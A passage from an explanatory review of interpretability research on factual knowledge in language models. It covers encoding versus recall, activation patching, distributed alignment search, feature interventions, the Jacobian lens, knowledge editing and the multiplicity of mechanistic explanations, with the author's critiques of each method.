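The text a fact came from can help separate these two possibilities, even for closed models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish encoding (a fact is stored somewhere in the parameters) from recall (the model can produce the fact when asked). They infer both from the model's answers alone.

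The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, because companies very probably include it in their training data. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another group. To test whether the model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the opening of the article, up to the bassist's name, and asked it to continue. They also tried the same passage followed by a question. They count a fact as encoded if the model can complete it in its original context.

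To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two of them asked for the bassist (the direct questions), and two gave his name and asked for the band (the reverse questions). The model answered each question eight times. If $c$ answers were right and $i$ were wrong, its grade for the question was

$$g = \frac{c}{c + i}$$

A fact counts as encoded if $g$ is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests, and as known if $g$ is above 0.5 on all four questions. The researchers measured encoding without reasoning tokens so that the model could not work out the answer from other facts.

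The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. In the smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models failed to encode fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle for the strongest models.

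However, the recall criterion is stricter than the encoding criterion, which exaggerates the contrast. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, independently of the others and whether or not it sees the original passage. It will pass at least one of the two encoding tests for $1 - 0.1^2 = 99$ per cent of the facts, but all four recall questions for only $0.9^4 = 66$ per cent. These figures are similar to the real ones, even though this model recalls facts just as well without the passage. Results for the same fact are surely correlated, so the real distortion is smaller. Comparing one encoding test with one direct question would remove it.

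### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues used page views to test whether rare facts are missing or only hard to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. Among the encoded facts, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones and 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. The gap between popular and rare facts was therefore 5 points for encoding and about 21 points for recall.

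Unequal criteria for encoding and recall could also produce this pattern. If models had a 95 per cent chance of passing each test for popular facts and an 88 per cent chance for rare ones, the gap would be about 1 point for encoding and 21 points for recall. The results still show that rare facts are harder to retrieve reliably, but they are weaker evidence that models store rare facts almost as well as popular ones.

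The evidence on reverse questions does not have this weakness, because the same criterion applies in both directions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the encoded facts when asked directly and 74 per cent when asked in reverse, a difference that earlier researchers called the reversal curse. But when the models could choose from four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. This counts against the interpretation, common in earlier work, that a model learns a fact in one direction only.

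Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the link in both directions and have trouble only with producing the answer. The multiple-choice results also fit a weaker explanation, because a model can choose "Love and Money" from a list of four bands using only an association between that name and Bobby Paterson, without any record of who formed the band. The results therefore show that some connection is present, but not what kind.

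### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning tokens helped most where direct recall was weakest. Each figure in the last column below is the result without reasoning plus the gain that Calderon and colleagues report.

| Encoded facts that the model recalls | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro, popular facts | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, rare facts | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | about 95% |
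| GPT-5, reverse questions | 74% | about 93% |

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of the facts that it had not encoded. This difference suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model to retrieve stored facts, for example by first writing down related ones. However, the facts that a model fails to encode are probably also more obscure and therefore harder to infer, so the comparison does not rule out that the model inferred some of the facts it recovered.

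Reasoning could also help by making the answers more varied, which raises the chance that one of the eight is right by luck. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason became more consistent, with a higher share of right answers to the same question, which luck can't explain. Consistency fell in the Gemma 3 models with 4 billion parameters or more, which had no such training and reasoned only because they were prompted to, so more varied answers may account for much of their improvement.

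These results mean that a wrong answer to a single direct question is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. The model may still produce the fact after the original passage, choose it from a list or reach it by reasoning. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge found by probes may be of this kind, in which case the right prompt would elicit it without access to hidden states. Researchers could test this directly on an open-weight model by taking the facts that a probe ranks correctly but the model never produces, supplying the text in which each fact originally appeared, and counting how many the model completes.

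## Interventions on internal activations

Probes and correlations between hidden states and answers can both pick out information that the model never uses. Suppose that two numbers in a hidden state, $a$ and $b$, are both 1 for birds and 0 for tools, and that the logit of "bird" is $3a$. Both numbers correlate perfectly with the model's answers, so only an intervention, a direct change to the model's internal activity, can show that the model uses $a$ and ignores $b$. For a bird, setting $a$ to 0 lowers the logit by 3, while setting $b$ to 0 leaves it unchanged.

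### Activation patching on one fact

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from another run and measures how the output changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses a version called causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues developed. Causal tracing involves three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

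1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save its internal activity. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
2. In the altered run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore the saved outputs of the feed-forward blocks at one token position, in this example across ten neighbouring layers. The model then computes the rest as usual.

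Repeating the third run for every position and layer shows where the saved activity brings "Seattle" back. The fraction restored is

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{altered}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{altered}}}$$

Other researchers measure a logit difference instead of a probability, and the choice can matter a great deal. The quantity $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ is the logit difference between "Seattle" and all other tokens combined. The patched probability below is invented.

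| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.923 | 2.48 |
| Altered | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| Patched | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| Fraction restored | 5% | 42% |

This patch looks unimportant when measured by probability, but it closes almost half of the logit gap. The activity it restores may be one of several contributions that together bring back the answer.

A successful patch shows that the saved activity is enough to restore the answer when the rest of the run is noisy. It doesn't show that the activity is necessary, because restoring a different position might work as well. Researchers can test whether it is necessary by putting altered activity into the clean run.

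### Category membership or similarity

Patching can also test claims about how a model organises categories. If people or models relied only on a hierarchy, they would extend a category's properties equally to all its members. Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agree that both are birds. He suggested that people may instead judge how similar the category and the member are.

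Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested both explanations on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, they stated that birds are "daxable", a made-up property, and asked whether robins are too. They used 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, and 2,016 pairs of a category and a non-member. Half of the non-members were very similar to the category, such as bees for birds, and half were very different, such as cabinets. They measured similarity with word vectors learned from text and, separately, with vectors fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects.

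The models' answers matched category membership in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. The probability of "Yes" also correlated with similarity, at 0.26 to 0.42 for the text-based measure and 0.59 to 0.68 for the human one. These correlations overstate the separate effect of similarity, because a quarter of the pairs were non-members chosen for being dissimilar. But similar pairs also received a higher average probability of "Yes" within both the member and non-member groups.

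The outputs therefore suggest that both membership and similarity matter, but not whether the model computes them separately. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for an internal variable that records whether one thing is a kind of another. Such a variable may be spread over many numbers in a hidden state, so they used distributed alignment search, a method that learns a rotation $R$ of the hidden state and then swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two prompts:

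$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top M R \,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Here $M$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. Suppose the base prompt asks about birds and robins, and the source prompt asks about birds and orchids. If the chosen coordinates record category membership, swapping them should change the answer about robins from "Yes" to "No". The method learns $R$ from 3,000 prompts. Its score on new prompts is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, and swaps with no effect would score about 50 per cent.

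Swaps worked best at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B, and worked poorly at the first noun. A method this flexible might create an effect by itself, so the researchers also trained it to make the models answer with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view". The method always scored lower on this control.

They then tested the same coordinates on hard pairs only, which were dissimilar members and similar non-members.

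| Model | Text-based similarity: all pairs | Text-based similarity: hard pairs | Human similarity: all pairs | Human similarity: hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 81% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 85% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 87% | 82% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 85% | 85% | 67% |

The scores fell by 3 to 5 points with the text-based measure and by 17 or 18 with the human one. They should have stayed about the same if the coordinates recorded only membership. In another experiment, the method learned only from similar members and dissimilar non-members, so membership and similarity predicted the same answers. The coordinates it found also did much worse on hard pairs, so they depended largely on similarity.

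Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' internal states entangle similarity with category membership. This is evidence against a pure hierarchy, which earlier studies of inheritance such as COMPS used to define a correct answer. But some of the fall in the score may have another cause. The score compares each answer with the one that membership predicts, and the models probably get more of the hard pairs wrong even without a swap. Similarity could therefore influence the answer elsewhere in the model. Comparing the scores with the models' accuracy on the same pairs without a swap would show how much of the fall the coordinates explain.

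### Two steps in one forward pass

In Collins and Quillian's theory, people also combine stored links. A model may do the same when it completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", first identifying Texas and then Texas's capital, or it may have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Both routes produce the same output and, in an ordinary transformer, use the same amount of computation.

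Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks, made of 30 million features, which are units that are usually inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. For the Dallas prompt, they found groups of features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and "say Austin", and traced how these influenced one another. The replacement only approximates the real model, so they tested the resulting hypothesis by changing the features' activity in the original model.

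Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that favour naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features that favour naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

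If the model had used only a direct link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California would not have produced Sacramento. The result is therefore good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step. But Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so the memorised link operates alongside the two-step route. The swap doesn't measure how much each route contributes to the normal answer.

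The researchers suppressed a group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual activity, a strong intervention that may put the model in a state no real text would produce. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, so the Dallas result shows that a model can answer in two steps but doesn't show how often it does.

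### Which internal states affect an answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) tests two-step recall on 50 prompts in three newer Claude models. It uses a refinement of the logit lens that allows for what later layers usually do to a hidden state:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The Jacobian lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the hidden states of each layer. It uses a matrix $J_\ell$, which is the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final hidden states, calculated over 1,000 prompts. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the method would be the same as the ordinary logit lens.

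The researchers can then swap the strengths of two directions and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across all 50 prompts, such swaps made the expected answer the most probable one 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

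The direction for "spider" might already contain part of the answer "8", and if so, the swap would not show that the model works in two steps. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers' directions. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

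The researchers also built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted on 28 per cent, and on 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values.

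In studies that compare whole hidden states, such as those using representational similarity analysis, a similarity score may mostly reflect the large remainder, which has little effect on two-step answers. The lens has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it selects directions by their average effect on the model's words, but that does not guarantee that the directions carry unspoken intermediate steps.

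A test with eight passages in different languages shows most clearly that a model can represent a concept without using it for the task. For a Spanish passage, the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages. The lens found "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks. Swapping it with "French" changed the language the model named, and changed its answer to a question about a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

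This representation of Spanish appears in the hidden states during every task, but reading them alone would not show that the model can continue the text without it. The model must use some other representation of the language for that task. Gurnee and colleagues report that simple factual recall can also proceed without the lens directions. The probability of "bird" after "A robin is a" and the answer to a harder question about robins may therefore depend on different internal states.

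The lens covers only concepts that have a one-token name, and its readings are sometimes meaningless. The researchers also have no way to predict which tasks will depend on its directions.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase and colleagues tested whether the best way to replace a fact is to change the parameters where patching suggests the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they compared the fraction restored by causal tracing with the success of ROME. This method edits one layer's parameters so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

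At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures to predict from tracing. And if an edit can override a fact in almost any layer, a successful edit is poor evidence that the model stored the fact in that layer.

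Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task that resembled tracing more closely, in which the edit had to make the correct answer more probable despite the noise. Tracing results helped predict success in this task, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better. They nevertheless consider causal tracing a reasonable way to locate information. It identifies activity that carries a fact while the model processes a prompt, which is different from identifying which parameters to change in order to replace the fact.

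### Several explanations of one network

Interventions may also fail to single out one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to test very large numbers of possible explanations. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two of the ways to compute it are

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$

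$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

Two algorithms can produce identical outputs for all inputs through different intermediate steps. A researcher might hope to learn which steps a network uses by changing its internal activity. Méloux and colleagues tried many ways of matching the steps of two such algorithms to the hidden units of a network with two hidden layers of three units each. They found 159 matches that perfectly predicted the effect of every swap of internal activity, including matches for both algorithms.

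They also tried the opposite approach, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the units in each part. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. The result resembles Anderson's argument about mental images, although here they could see and change everything inside the system.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of perfect matches rising from 8 to 3,700 as the width of the hidden layers grew from 2 to 5 units. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks, which may reduce the number of explanations for them too. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

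Researchers also disagree about the method that Rodriguez and colleagues used. According to Méloux and colleagues, Aleksandar Makelov and others argued in 2023 that swapping coordinates can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the model works. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied in 2024 that the explanations are still useful if they predict and control the model's behaviour. That is a good defence of using the method to control a model, but it doesn't establish how the model organises its knowledge when nobody intervenes.

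Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out, or several independent tests of each explanation. Researchers can also make narrower claims, such as that a representation of Texas affects the answer to the Dallas prompt. That claim doesn't depend on choosing between the many detailed accounts that may fit the data.

### One question, three methods

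The methods differ in how they would test whether a model uses the category "bird" to complete "The body of a canary is covered in" with "feathers".

1. **Response time.** People may take longer to confirm that a canary has feathers than that it is yellow, but a weaker association could explain the delay as well as an extra step through "bird" could. Generation time in an adaptive model has the same ambiguity.
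2. **Token probabilities.** As in COMPS, the researcher replaces "canary" with a made-up bird. If "feathers" is much more probable than it is for a made-up fish, the model can apply the category's property to a new member, but it may still have memorised the fact about canaries.
3. **Intervention.** The researcher keeps the original prompt but replaces the model's internal representation of "bird" with "fish". If the answer changes to "scales", the model's answer depends on the category. If it stays "feathers", the model may use a direct link, or the researcher may have changed the wrong states. Swapping in an unrelated concept with equal strength checks that the change in the answer is specific to "fish".

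| | Response or generation time | Token probabilities | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A clock | Log probabilities, or many sampled answers | The model's parameters and hidden states |
| Main assumption | The extra time comes from the step under study | Frequency, wording and co-occurrence do not explain the difference | The change affects only the intended content and keeps the model in a realistic state |
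| Presence | Weak evidence, because other parts of the system affect the time | Good evidence that the model has some relevant information, if the controls work | Good evidence for the states that the researcher changed |
| Arrangement | Can favour one theory if the theories predict different times | Can favour one theory, but does not fix the similarity of hidden states | Can test particular links, such as Texas to Austin, but not a whole arrangement |
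| Use | Does not identify which internal state the model used | Does not identify which internal state the model used | Direct evidence for the prompts tested |

The methods work best together. Measuring token probabilities takes little compute, so a researcher can compare thousands of concepts and find cases where a hierarchy and simple association predict different answers. The researcher can then intervene on those cases, where a change in the answer would be most informative.
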